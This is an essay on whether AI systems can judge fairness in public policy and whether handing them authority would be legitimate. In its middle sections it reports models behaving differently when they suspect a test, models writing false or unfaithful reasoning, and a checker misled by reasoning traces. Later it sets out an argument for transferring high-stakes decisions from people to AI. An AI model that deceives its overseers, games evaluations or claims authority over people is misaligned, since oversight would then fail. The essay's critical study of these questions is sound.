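Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. Anthropic, for example, calls its document a constitution. The public can read and criticise such a document more easily than thousands of separate ratings. But a principle such as "treat people fairly" is compatible with both an *ε* of 0.8 and an *ε* of 1, so the rest of the training still determines which value the model uses.

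The developer's country seems to matter in some tests and not in others. Barmettler found no difference between Chinese and Western models on the Swiss questionnaire, but other researchers have found Chinese models more favourable to centralised government. Buying models from several countries may therefore give a government less variety than it expects.

### The same mistake in every office

The models in the Swiss study agreed with each other more than politicians from the same party did. Barmettler took the leading model from each of 19 families and found an average agreement of 92.3 per cent on the questionnaire, compared with 88.6 per cent among party colleagues. The models may agree because their answers are good or just because they share training.

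Suppose a hundred councils decide how to treat claimants who care for a relative they don't live with. If the councils rely on their own officials, some will be generous and some strict. A charity that compares their decisions can find the strict councils, ask for their reasons and use the generous ones to show that another approach works. If all hundred councils use the same model and it doesn't account for unpaid care, every decision will look normal because the charity will have no different decisions to compare it with.

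Using the same model in all hundred councils helps them treat like cases alike, but it also spreads each error across the whole country. An update to the model could change every council's policy overnight without a vote in any of them. Once somebody finds an error, though, one correction can fix it everywhere, which is much faster than retraining each council's staff.

A second model may not catch such an error. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, according to the Brazilian news report *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026).

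### Tilting a model on purpose

In February 2024, Google's Gemini image generator failed very publicly. Google had added hidden instructions to make pictures of people more diverse, because earlier systems had produced stereotypes. Susienka recounts in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, a 2026 article in the journal *Philosophy of AI*, that the system then drew German soldiers of 1943 as a racially mixed group. A Google executive said the company had failed to allow for cases that clearly should not show a range of people.

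The public noticed because the pictures were absurd. A tilt in advice about public spending would be much harder to see. A developer could train a model on examples that treat an *ε* of 0.8 as common sense, or a ministry could add a hidden instruction to give more weight to growth. Each recommendation would still fall within the range that reasonable people accept, so the tilt would be visible only to someone looking for a pattern across hundreds of them. If the public used the same model, the tilt could affect voters' opinions as well as the advice officials receive.

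Inspecting the training material might not catch it either. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a stress test in which training data passed safety screening but still left a model behaving in ways its developers didn't want. The test wasn't about fairness or public policy, but it shows that a government can't rely on a supplier's assurance that every training example looked harmless.

The government could instead test the finished model, using many pairs such as A and B. But a model might behave differently if it detected the test. In an OpenAI study that Exame describes, six models' output mentioned a suspected evaluation in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, but in only 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of the real coding sessions examined. Hiding test cases among ordinary work would reduce this problem.

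### The reasons a model gives

Officials might hope to find a hidden influence by reading the model's reasoning. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how well that works by giving two models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the models often wrote false arguments for those answers. According to a later study that Exame also reports, failing to mention a hint doesn't necessarily make an explanation unfaithful, because the hint can still shape the written steps. For some models, other measures rated more than half of the explanations classed as unfaithful as faithful.

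Those two models are old, but newer ones need written reasoning less. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. For example, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any steps. Earlier models could only do this with problems that would take about 6 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, the reasoning it does write may not include the step that settled its answer.

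A good explanation can even mislead a checker. In a simulated security task, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The checker missed 19 per cent of them when it saw only the actions, but 51 per cent when it also read the full reasoning. OpenAI's documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain the result. In other tests, reading the reasoning has helped.

A stated reason can be useful to a council even if it didn't cause the recommendation. If a model recommends policy B because "the poorer group gains half as much again", councillors can check the arithmetic and decide how much that gain matters. They judge human advisers' arguments in the same way, without knowing every motive behind them. But if a party's name on the proposal biased the model against it, the model may list five sound objections and leave out the five equally sound replies. Asking for the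 best case on each side, with the party's name removed, would guard against such omissions better than asking the model why it reached its conclusion.

### Can an AI be objective about fairness?

Susienka argues that no AI can be neutral about values, because people choose its data, label the examples, set the cut-offs and decide which errors to tolerate. For example, a bank that wants to avoid lending to people who won't repay may design a system that rejects some reliable borrowers to exclude more of the risky ones. The system serves the bank's aim, which isn't the same as judging everybody accurately. More data won't necessarily help when an injustice is widespread, since a larger sample will contain the same pattern.

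The argument is persuasive about neutrality. Any choice between A and B needs an *ε*, and refusing to choose one usually means comparing total incomes, which amounts to choosing 0. A minister making the same comparison also needs an *ε*, so the argument gives no reason to prefer human advice. Susienka's objection to leaving high-stakes decisions to machines concerns what people owe one another. It doesn't depend on humans being neutral, and she would maintain it even if a machine always reached the right answer.

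"Objective" can also mean impartial, and a system that applies the Treasury's 1.3 to every household is objective in that sense, even though the number reflects a choice. If moral realists are right, human involvement doesn't prevent an AI from reaching the truth about fairness, just as a telescope built by people can still show what is there. But it does mean that nobody should treat an answer as objective merely because a machine produced it.

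### Choosing a principle before knowing who gains

If someone has to choose the values, the procedure for choosing them could at least be fair. In Rawls's thought experiment, people choose principles from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tried a version of this in five online studies with 2,508 participants in total, reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023).

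Each participant harvested trees for money in a group of four, with an AI assistant to help. The other three members were actually computer programs. Each player had a field, and some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. In half of the conditions, participants chose behind the veil, before learning which field they had, and in the rest they chose afterwards.

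In four of the five studies, people behind the veil were more likely to choose help for the worst off. In the second study, which had 890 participants, the veil multiplied the odds of that choice by 2.6. If half of the people who knew their position had favoured the worst off, about 72 per cent of those behind the veil would have done so. In the other three studies with this effect, the multiplier ranged from 2.2 to 9.3.

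The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Some now stood to lose by repeating their first choice. Among people in this position who had first chosen to help the worst off, 66 per cent of the veil group repeated that choice in the second study, compared with 30 per cent of the others. People who had chosen the largest harvest were much less likely to repeat their choice, and the veil made little difference to whether they did. Participants who explained their choice in terms of fairness were also more likely to repeat it. In the first study, such explanations predicted choices behind the veil far better than political views or attitudes to risk.

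Two results make the finding harder to interpret. In the fourth study, participants knew that the other players were programs, so there was nobody to treat unfairly, yet the veil still increased support for helping the worst off. In the fifth, the veil had no clear effect when the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B" and showed only charts of the outcomes. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that people need words to reason about morality. It's also possible that the phrase "the players who are most disadvantaged" appealed to people more than a bar on a chart did.

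People reasoning from behind the veil can also disagree about the principle. In *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, Buchak explains that the economist John Harsanyi used the same device to argue that everyone's wellbeing counts equally, whereas Rawls concluded that only the worst off count. Buchak takes a view in between, giving more weight to people who are relatively worse off but some weight to everyone. The participants had only two options, so they couldn't express a view like hers. They also couldn't choose to guarantee a minimum and then maximise the total, which people favoured in some earlier experiments.

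All the participants lived in the United Kingdom, and the largest harvesting bonus was £1.50. In a 2023 interview with the magazine Nautilus, *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?*, Weidinger and her co-author Iason Gabriel called the work a proof of concept. They said that choosing principles for AI also requires democratically legitimate methods.

A council could use the idea more precisely by asking residents for a number instead of a choice between two principles. A resident who picks policy B without knowing her group reveals only that her *ε* is above about 0.9. It might be 1.3, or she might care only about the worst off. The council could narrow this down by offering her more pairs of policies, in which the richer group loses just as much but the poorer group gains less and less, until she stops choosing the policy that helps the poorer group. It could then publish residents'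 answers and have the machine apply the number the council adopts. Residents would still disagree, but their answers would lie along a single line, so if each person prefers numbers closer to their own, the median answer will beat or tie with any other in a majority vote. Choosing the median would therefore avoid the cycle that arose over Ruth and Omar's laptop.

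## What is the case for giving AI authority over such choices?

When a council publishes residents' answers and has a machine apply the median, people still choose the values. Some writers would give machines more authority. They argue that officials have a duty to use the best method, that machines are impartial, and, most ambitiously, that future AIs may have better character and greater ability than people.

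### The duty to use the best method

The simplest argument has four premises:

1. Officials owe the people they govern the best decisions they can make with reasonable effort.
2. This duty covers how they decide, so they must use a provably better method if one is available, unless they have an exceptional reason not to.
3. Human judgment fails in predictable ways.
4. An AI system could provably decide better.

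If all four are true, officials will wrong people by ignoring such a system once it exists.

The first two premises are hard to reject. Most patients would feel wronged by a hospital that kept using an inaccurate blood test because the staff liked it. The philosopher Jason Brennan defends a similar "competence principle", under which it is presumptively unjust to take away someone's liberty or property through an incompetent decision. He uses it to argue for epistocracy, rule by those who know best, but one can accept that competence matters and still think other things matter too.

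There is good evidence for the third premise. The Gates Foundation put $1.7 billion into small schools, partly because so many of the best-performing schools were small. Howard Wainer and Harris Zwerling looked at 1,662 schools in Pennsylvania and found that many of the worst were small too. A small school's average depends on fewer pupils, so chance can move it further up or down. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts became more confident, but not more accurate, as their expertise grew, and that they didn't clearly beat even crude statistical extrapolation in any field. In a review of 136 studies comparing expert judgment with mechanical prediction, the formulas were more accurate in about half and roughly as accurate in most of the rest.

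These results only partly support the fourth premise, because they come from simple formulas making predictions. A formula gives the same answer every time, but a language model may not. The models that Hosseini and Khanna tested changed their divisions when the goods came in a different order. Supporters of the argument count sensitivity to order among the human flaws that machines lack. In an experiment by Solomon Asch, for example, people thought better of a man described as "intelligent" first and "envious" last than of a man described with the same words in reverse.

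The word "provably" is harder to justify. On a factual question, a system can show that it is reliable through its record. If it has forecast homelessness better than the city's analysts for five years, a council that ignores its forecasts owes tenants an explanation. On a question of value, a proof has to start from something people already accept. Suppose a council has adopted the Treasury's 1.3 as its *ε*, and its officials recommend policy A, with incomes of 20 and 100. The system can prove that policy B, with incomes of 30 and 70, is better by the council's own standard. But it can't prove that 1.3 is the right number, and if the council had chosen 0.8, policy A would be better.

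A machine can sometimes avoid the problem by finding an option that nobody had considered. For example, it might find a policy C with incomes of 30 and 105, which leaves the poorer group as well off as policy B does and the richer group better off than under either alternative. Policy C is better than both at every value of *ε*, so the council doesn't have to agree on a value first, although someone who objects to the gap itself might still prefer B. The duty to listen to the machine seems strongest in cases like this.

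Supporters also suggest judging past decisions by simulating the alternatives and counting a policy as good if they would all have turned out worse. People would usually agree that war is worse than peace, but they would disagree about closer ties with a formerly hostile government, which some might see as progress and others as a betrayal of allies. Supporters reply that if nobody can tell whether the machine chose the best option, nobody can easily tell that it did meaningful damage either. That may be true, but it undermines their argument, because the duty applies only to a method that has proved itself.

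The official conclusion is only that once a system is ethical as well as accurate, politicians must consult it and take its suggestions seriously, though they still decide. But the argument may support more than that, because if the system really is the better method, a minister who consults it and then overrules it is using a worse one. Any reason to limit the system to advice would have to come from elsewhere, such as people's right to govern themselves.

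### A judge with no place in society

The argument from impartiality starts with Rawls:

1. Fair rules for a society are the ones people would choose behind the veil of ignorance.
2. Real people can't fully set aside what they know about their position.
3. A machine has no relatives to favour, no class and no election to win.
4. Rawls's reasoning is precise enough to program, because a computer can apply maximin.

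A machine could therefore write a fairer social contract than people could.

The second premise is largely true. Weidinger and colleagues kept players in a harvesting game from knowing their own positions, but nobody can make citizens forget whether they are rich. The third premise is also true, but a machine with no interests of its own can still be biased. The models judged the same parliamentary motion differently depending on which party's name was on it.

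The fourth premise hides a choice. Advocates illustrate the method with an example from traffic planning, in which everyone takes one of two routes through life. People on the wide route lose 10 years of healthy life to illness, however many others take it. On the narrow route the loss grows with crowding, up to 10 years if everyone is on it. If a share *p* of the population takes the wide route, the average loss is

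10*p* + 10(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup>

If people choose for themselves, they will all take the narrow route, since it is never worse, and each will lose 10 years. The average loss is lowest when *p* is one half. Half the population then loses 10 years and the other half loses 5, for an average of 7.5.

That is an improvement, but it doesn't come from applying maximin. The worst-off person loses 10 years whatever *p* is, so maximin ranks all the possible splits equally. The calculation minimises the average loss, which is the utilitarian aim that Rawls rejected. A computer can calculate correctly and still apply a different theory from the one its designers intended.

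The published reply is that the project misapplies Rawls. For Rawls, a social contract is an agreement among free and equal persons who will live under it, and who use their own sense of justice to make and maintain it. An AI isn't free, because other people set its goals, and it isn't one of the people the contract will govern. Advocates of an AI-written contract do let the population change the underlying algorithm. But to stay faithful to Rawls, people would have to decide on each change themselves from behind the veil of ignorance. If they can do that, they could have written the contract the same way, without an AI.

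This argument succeeds against the claim that the contract would be Rawlsian, but it is weaker against the claim that the contract would be fair. Rawls also wrote that, because everyone behind the veil has the same information and reasons in the same way, we can view the agreement from the standpoint of one person chosen at random. If one person can work out what everyone would agree to, perhaps a machine can too. The machine's answer would be a proposal, which people would still have to examine and accept before it became their agreement.

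### Handing decisions over

Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, makes a much larger claim. A handoff is a transfer of high-stakes decisions from people to AI systems, either deliberately or by degrees. The blogger argues that a handoff of the right kind is the future to aim for. The essay is about whether it should happen, not when. Its main premises are these:

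1. Developers can make AIs more virtuous than people.
2. AIs will become much more intelligent than people.
3. Many important decisions will come too fast for people to make them well.
4. People who merely consult AIs will ignore the advice that matters most.

To support the first premise, the essay argues that developers can aim directly at honesty and compassion, whereas evolution is indifferent to morality. It also says that current models are already friendlier and more reflective than people. The blogger would generally prefer Claude's decisions to those of most presidents, if Claude were coherent enough to do the job.

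The claim that AIs could be supremely virtuous is a forecast that goes beyond present evidence. Models give thoughtful moral advice, but in *Blind Refusal* they refused most requests for help with evading unjust rules. Friendly conversation is weak evidence of how a system would use power, because companies have commercial reasons to make their products pleasant. One reader who commented on Forethought's site doubted that anything without a body, or a risk of extinction, could have a feeling for what is at stake.

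The second premise is also a forecast, but a better supported one, because models already outperform most people on many tasks whose answers can be checked. The essay's examples of future decisions include how to divide the resources of space without wasting them on competition, and how to protect civilisation from small groups with very destructive technology. These decisions depend heavily on facts, and intelligence should help most with the factual questions.

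The third premise assumes that events will keep speeding up. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a handoff might slow them down, perhaps within weeks. AIs that shared human values would be alarmed by the pace of progress, and they might be better than people at negotiating a slowdown, which would give people more time to decide for themselves. The post also allows that events might go far faster. Speed matters little for a city's rent support, since a council has months to decide on a cut. Even a hospital that must place a kidney within hours can settle its ranking rule in advance.

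The fourth premise explains why Bentham's Bulldog thinks good advice isn't enough. Many people who conclude that eating meat is wrong go on eating it, and the blogger expects people to treat an AI's moral conclusions the same way, especially the unwelcome ones. People have already corrected the errors they didn't mind correcting, so they will resist correcting the rest. The essay compares giving humans a veto to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

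The observation about human behaviour is plausible. The chess comparison assumes more, because the result of a chess game shows who was right. If a council rejects a machine's plan to end payments to two thousand households, no later result will show whether the council was weak-willed or had noticed something the machine missed.

### Why the AIs should change their minds

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want AIs that simply carry out today's values. Nearly every past society practised some form of oppression that now looks indefensible, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first exception. An AI that locked in the values of an earlier century would have preserved that century's mistakes, and one that locked in our values could preserve ours. The blogger suggests that these may include neglecting the suffering of wild animals and, in future, of conscious digital minds.

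The essay also argues that small differences in moral theory could lead to enormous differences in outcome. Totalism holds that the best population is the one with the most total welfare. A critical-level theory counts an extra life as an improvement only if its welfare is above some threshold. For example, 1,000 people with a welfare of 2 each are better than 100 people with a welfare of 15 each under totalism, but worse under a critical-level theory with a threshold of 5.

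| | Value under totalism | Value under the critical-level theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 2 | 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 | 1,000 × (2 − 5) = −3,000 |
| 100 people at 15 | 100 × 15 = 1,500 | 100 × (15 − 5) = 1,000 |

Totalists would choose the larger population, which the other theory counts as worse than having nobody. A civilisation that filled the galaxy by following the wrong theory could therefore waste nearly everything it had. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run on a compromise between reasonable theories would have less than a tenth of the value of the best world, and that a world guided by no theory would have less than a tenth of that. No evidence could confirm these guesses today.

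The alternative is AIs that examine moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The essay lists six conditions that should be met before people hand over most critical decisions.

| Condition | What it requires | Where things stand |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Strong evidence of no hidden aims, from good behaviour when bad behaviour was possible or from inspecting the model's workings | AISI reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening |
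| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, and views that people don't already hold; philosophers could judge whether AIs surpass the best humans | Bentham's Bulldog puts current models below doctoral students and above most undergraduates |
| No lock-in | Willingness to go on revising values | Models express concern about lock-in when asked, which is weak evidence of what they would do |
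| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | The best model passed 80.1 per cent of Ajayi and colleagues' strict comparisons |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for each decision, and immense superiority before AIs take most of them | A forecast |
| Testing | Success in lower-stakes work such as running a company, then a period of making high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AI | DeepMind's sharing rule won votes in a game worth at most £8 to a player |

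Another commenter noticed that the first two conditions are in tension. If human values turn out to be mistaken, an AI that discovers this will disagree with people and so look misaligned. One could reply that the AI is aligned with the aim of finding what is right, rather than with anyone's current opinions. But its behaviour would look the same to people as that of an AI whose values had gone wrong, and they have no reliable way yet to tell the two apart.

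Other commenters worried that whoever gained control of a governing AI would control every institution that relied on it, since companies and states can rewrite an AI's mind in a way nobody can rewrite a person's. Bentham's Bulldog answered that an AI controlled by a corporation wouldn't be virtuous and so wouldn't qualify for a handoff. One commenter replied that the owner could make the AI virtuous first and seize control afterwards, which none of the six conditions prevents.

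The essay does propose safeguards against such power grabs. Governments could require models from rival companies to agree on a plan, with investigators checking for collusion, or an international project could build the AIs. Requiring agreement would make it harder for a company to favour itself, but it wouldn't reveal mistakes that all the models had learned from the same human writing.

Bentham's Bulldog also wants an early handoff to be reversible, through a legal process like a constitutional convention. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* similarly recommends keeping human institutions in working order, in case the AIs hand decisions back. A commenter there thought that wouldn't be enough. People learn to judge difficult decisions by making them, so officials who only review an AI's proposals may sound competent long after they have lost the ability to write their own.

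### A parliament of moral theories

If moral realism is true, Bentham's Bulldog wants the AIs to find the moral facts and act on them. If there are no moral facts, the essay proposes that the AIs act as though a parliament of moral theories were deciding, with each theory's seats proportional to the share of people who would accept it after ideal reflection. In the essay's example, 50 per cent of people would become totalists, 20 per cent would accept a critical-level theory, and 30 per cent would hold a person-affecting view, on which there is usually no moral reason to bring extra happy people into existence.

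The essay doesn't specify how the parliament would vote, and that matters a great deal. Suppose its members must decide who gets the laptop when Ruth already has the bicycle and Omar has the desk. The utilitarian rule has 50 seats, maximin has 30, and members who want the two people's shares to be as equal in value as possible have 20.

| Seats | Rule | Order of preference for the laptop |
|---|---|---|
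| 50 | Utilitarian | Ruth, Omar, nobody |
| 30 | Maximin | Omar, then Ruth and nobody equally |
| 20 | Equality | Nobody, Omar, Ruth |

A vote between Ruth and Omar is tied at 50 seats each, so one more seat on either side would decide it. If the utilitarians had that seat, they would win every vote, however the other members voted. A lottery weighted by seats would protect the smaller groups, but one time in five the laptop would be thrown away. The members could also bargain, with the utilitarians giving way here in return for support on something they cared about more. That would probably work best over many decisions, but it requires a way of comparing how much is at stake under each theory, which raises the same problem as comparing Ruth's satisfaction with Omar's.

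Allocating the seats is no easier. A commenter on the essay who had voted for Brexit complained of repeatedly being told the reason for that vote, always wrongly, and doubted that even a superintelligence could infer someone's values from such data. According to the LessWrong post, the AIs would have to learn people's moral judgments, work out the values behind them, and then find some consensus among those values. The post predicts that the last step will be "a complete mess".

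More data might help with people's present opinions, but the parliament depends on the opinions they would reach after reflection. In the subtitle of a November 2026 essay listed by Forethought, Stefan Torges suggested one obstacle: AI can speed up learning but not "becoming". Caring for a dying parent may change how someone sees the claims of the sick, and a faster computer doesn't give anyone that experience sooner.

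### Would people recognise the result?

An AI that followed moral arguments wherever they led might arrive at a world that nobody alive today would want. Bentham's Bulldog offers several answers to this fear. Values will drift over long periods anyway, and without guidance they will drift towards whatever spreads most easily. Preventing all drift would require locking in present values, with the dangers already described. A world without a handoff to AI might also contain atrocities that would horrify people today.

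Another answer appeals to what people would want if they knew more. Someone about to drink a glass of poison has a reason not to, even if she doesn't know it's poisoned, because she would refuse it if she knew. In the same way, the blogger argues, people have reason to pursue whatever they would value after ideal reflection. But the woman already wanted to stay alive, and learning about the poison only helps her do that, whereas moral reflection might change what she wants. Someone who doubts that there are moral facts has less reason than a believer to say she ought to welcome that change.

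The most practical answer is a deal in which people keep control of the solar system and AIs decide how to use the rest of the universe, which most people don't care much about. This might satisfy both sides, since someone who wants a home near her work has no use for distant galaxies. Although the essay favours AIs making nearly all important decisions, this deal would give them no authority over the allocation problems that governments face now, such as housing, benefits and kidneys. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that serious moral errors might then continue in the solar system, in exchange for avoiding them everywhere else.

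### Do good reasoners end up with good values?

The handoff argument works only if reflection improves AIs' values rather than merely changing them. The AI safety researcher known as davidad is optimistic that it does. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* quotes davidad's view that "every good AI is good in the same way", while each rogue AI goes wrong differently. If that is right, good AIs could recognise each other and form a coalition against the rest. In *Dialogue* (2026), davidad and Gabriel Alfour debated whether minds naturally converge on an idea of good, and Alfour sharply disagreed with davidad.

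AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, had earlier discouraged Davidad by becoming superhuman at Go without acquiring human values. It showed that great ability in one field doesn't bring good values with it. But language models learn from human writing, which is full of moral judgments, so they may start closer to human values.

According to the notes to Forethought's podcast on the essay, smart AIs won't necessarily converge on good values. A thief who thinks carefully, for example, may become better at stealing. Even Bentham's Bulldog says that general superintelligence might or might not bring philosophical ability.

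The podcast's host, Fin Moorhouse, also doubted that repeated self-evaluation, as in the escalating ladder, would work as well as the plan needs. If each step has a 90 per cent chance of going well, and no later step repairs a failure, the chance that ten steps all go well is about 35 per cent. A shared bias would be worse than occasional random failures. AI graders that slightly overrated fluent writing would choose fluent successors, which might overrate it more, and after several rounds the AIs could be very persuasive without being any wiser. Developers could limit this by involving human philosophers at every stage, but only while the philosophers could follow the arguments.

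People could also reject any AI whose conclusions seemed too strange. According to the podcast notes, this could lock in something mediocre. If a panel of eighteenth-century gentlemen had graded machines on their moral reasoning, many of them would probably have thought a machine that defended equal rights for women was defective, and the panel would have kept one that shared their prejudices and expressed them well. A modern panel could make the same kind of mistake without noticing. But a panel that accepted every strange conclusion would have no protection against a machine whose reasoning was faulty.

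Which conclusions count as too strange depends partly on what the AIs are for. The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, wants them to be good at philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, because they will have to extend human concepts to new situations. On the podcast, Bentham's Bulldog leaned towards telling AIs to do what is objectively good, though he expected this to match what people would want on reflection in the end. The choice of instruction matters mainly if the two differ, in which case an AI following Carlsmith's standard would stop where human reflection stops, while one following Bentham's Bulldog's would go further.

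A council can take time to test a strange conclusion before accepting or rejecting it. If a model produces an argument that the city should spend its rent support on people who haven't yet moved there, councillors can publish the argument, invite replies and return to it in a year. They would lose some time if the argument was right, but they would avoid cutting off current tenants because of an untested argument.

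## Would rule by a better reasoner be legitimate?

Suppose the councillors publish the machine's strange argument, wait a year and find no good reply. Suppose this happens every time, and the machine's answers about who should get what are always better than those the council or its voters would have reached. A tenant who loses her rent support could agree that the plan is good and still ask what gives a machine the right to impose it on her. Philosophers usually divide that right into permission to enforce a decision and a duty on everyone else to obey it, even if they think it is mistaken.

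### What makes you boss?

The philosopher David Estlund thinks "because it knows best" is a bad answer to the tenant. In Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, he argues that "I'm right about what the law should be" doesn't imply "I should rule" without some principle that connects knowledge to power. The obvious candidate is that whoever knows best may make and enforce the law. But then we could decide whether Catholics have a right to rule everybody else just by deciding whether Catholicism is true. Estlund finds that implausible, and says the argument is no better with economists in place of Catholics. The same objection applies to a machine that knows best.

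People sensibly defer to doctors, but Estlund notes in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* (2009) that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, and most people have never consented to their government. In place of consent, he proposes that a justification for political power must be acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. Someone who believes that his race should rule the others isn't qualified, so his objection carries no weight. But a view can be qualified and still be wrong, so even if the pope has direct access to God's will, Estlund argues, that doesn't entitle the state to coerce atheists on Catholic grounds.

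Assuming that the machine is right therefore doesn't help it pass, because the test depends on what reasonable people can doubt. Estlund's own example was a proposal to give educated people more votes. A reasonable person could suspect that educated people share some trait, which nobody has thought to control for, that damages their moral judgment more than their education improves it. Estlund doesn't claim that they do, but he thinks the reasonable suspicion is enough to reject the proposal. The same suspicion fits language models fairly well, since Barmettler found that leading models agreed with each other on political questions more than members of the same party did. Someone could reasonably suspect that the models share a blind spot, even if this particular machine has none.

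Estlund argues that democracy has authority partly because it tends to produce good decisions, not only because it is fair. Tossing a coin would also be fair, since nobody could influence the outcome, and it would cost far less than an election, but it wouldn't give a law the same authority. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer shouldn't free a prisoner because he privately thinks the verdict was wrong, partly because trials tend to get things right. On Estlund's account, democracy is the most accurate procedure that all qualified people could accept, though there may be more accurate procedures that some of them couldn't accept. He could therefore grant everything this section assumes about the machine and still deny that it has authority.

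Caplan replied, also on Cato Unbound (2006), that "because I know best" seems a much better reason than "because there are more of us", and that the test of general acceptability looks close to circular. The first point only partly applies to Estlund, who doesn't rely on numbers alone. The charge of circularity is harder to answer. Somebody has to decide which views are qualified, and a reasonable person might also object to rule by voters who know nothing about the candidates. Estlund's best response is that extra votes for the educated, unlike equal votes, require some people to accept that they are worse judges than their neighbours. He suspects that no such ranking could be acceptable to everyone whose views are qualified.

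A machine complicates that response because it would outrank every citizen equally. Giving graduates extra votes insults everyone else in a way that giving power to a machine may not. But some people would still have to choose the machine, and others could reasonably want a different one.

### Judging power by its results

Instrumentalists reject the idea that power needs this kind of acceptance. *Defending the purely instrumental account of democratic legitimacy* (Arneson, 2003) holds that democracy, when legitimate, is so because it produces better consequences for people over time than any feasible alternative. Arneson's *Democracy is not intrinsically just* (2009) opens with a line from a Bertolt Brecht play: "things belong to people who are good for them". On this view, an equal vote has no independent value. Fabienne Peter's *Pure Epistemic Proceduralism* summarises the position as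 holding that legitimacy doesn't require political equality if it doesn't improve outcomes.

Arneson compares whole systems of government over time, so democracy would not necessarily lose its claim to rule as soon as a machine that reasons better became feasible. Such a machine might make better cuts to rent support but leave a city in which nobody remembers how to argue about a budget, or in which the machine's supplier has more power than the mayor. An instrumentalist has to count those effects too.

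The available options may also depend on who is choosing, a point that Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* raises against giving experts more authority. Residents might accept a higher local tax to protect rent support if they had voted for it, but refuse to pay it if a machine imposed it. Because the residents would then have more options than the machine, they could choose badly and still get a better result than a machine that chose perfectly.

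Jason Brennan tries to avoid Estlund's fallacy in his case for epistocracy, which rests on his competence principle. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he says he only needs to show that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. He imagines three juries. One ignores the evidence, another relies on conspiracy theories, and the third convicts the defendant for being a Muslim. Brennan argues that none has any authority over the defendant, even if he is guilty. In his view, voters who choose a government in these ways also wrong the people it will govern, and he would exclude the least competent from voting, for example with an exam.

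This argument shows at most that voters should not hold power. Someone would still have to show that the machine is fit to replace them. The competence principle also concerns how someone reached a decision, not whether the decision was correct. A method for ranking kidney patients would fail it if the ranking changed when someone shuffled the list, even if the method sometimes put the right patient first.

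Brennan accepts Estlund's acceptability requirement and concedes that a voter exam seems to violate it. Suppose one candidate would help the economy but undermine civil liberties, while the other would protect liberties but cause a recession. An exam heavy on economics would exclude people who reasonably think that economics isn't what matters in this election. Brennan concludes only that restricting the vote is less unjust than letting everybody vote. A government that wanted to certify a machine as the better reasoner would face the same difficulty, since whoever wrote the test would have to decide how much each kind of knowledge counts.

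A further problem applies even if nobody cares about equality. *Authority and Expertise* argues that the only plausible case for obeying experts is that their authority makes up for our own unreliability, and that this case fails if a policy of obeying them raises very similar problems. It may well fail here, because people who are bad at judging what is fair will probably also be bad at judging which AI is good at it, much as an investor who can't pick shares may be no better at picking a fund manager.

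### Reasons the tenant can weigh

In an essay on justice and AI, Gabriel reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. Following Rawls, Gabriel argues that when institutions shape people's lives and can coerce them, people must be able to know the principles behind those institutions and be in a position to accept them despite their moral differences. A private goal, such as a supplier's profit, can't justify using an AI system in such institutions. Developers and the bodies that use their systems also have a duty to test the systems before use and to explain their performance in nontechnical terms, so that the public can debate it.

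"The system has an excellent record" is a public reason of a sort, but it doesn't explain why the tenant's large loss is fairer than a small loss for everybody, so she has nothing to agree or disagree with.

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, develops this concern into a general argument about algocracy, a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people participate in decisions and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing the scope for both.

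Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. People used to shelve books with books and furniture with furniture. Amazon's software instead puts each item wherever there is room, which wastes less space, but the workers can no longer find anything without it. They know roughly what the system is for but can't follow what it does. Danaher thinks this level of understanding isn't enough when a state uses coercion. If software chooses whom to audit for tax evasion, taxpayers need to be able to examine the factors it uses, not just know that it looks for likely evaders. Trade secrets and official secrecy make this hard. So do programs that derive their own rules from data, and layers of software that interact in ways no single person understands.

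Danaher doesn't conclude that governments should dismantle such systems. They can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss, and a carefully built one might be less prejudiced than an official. He judges procedures both by their results and by how they treat people. Judging only by results might justify torturing a witness to get accurate evidence, and judging only by procedure might justify a respectful process that reliably did harm. So he considers the loss of understanding a serious drawback, but one to weigh against the benefits.

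A language model can give the tenant an argument that she can judge for herself, whether or not that argument produced the recommendation. She would understand more than the warehouse workers do, but would have no more say in the decision.

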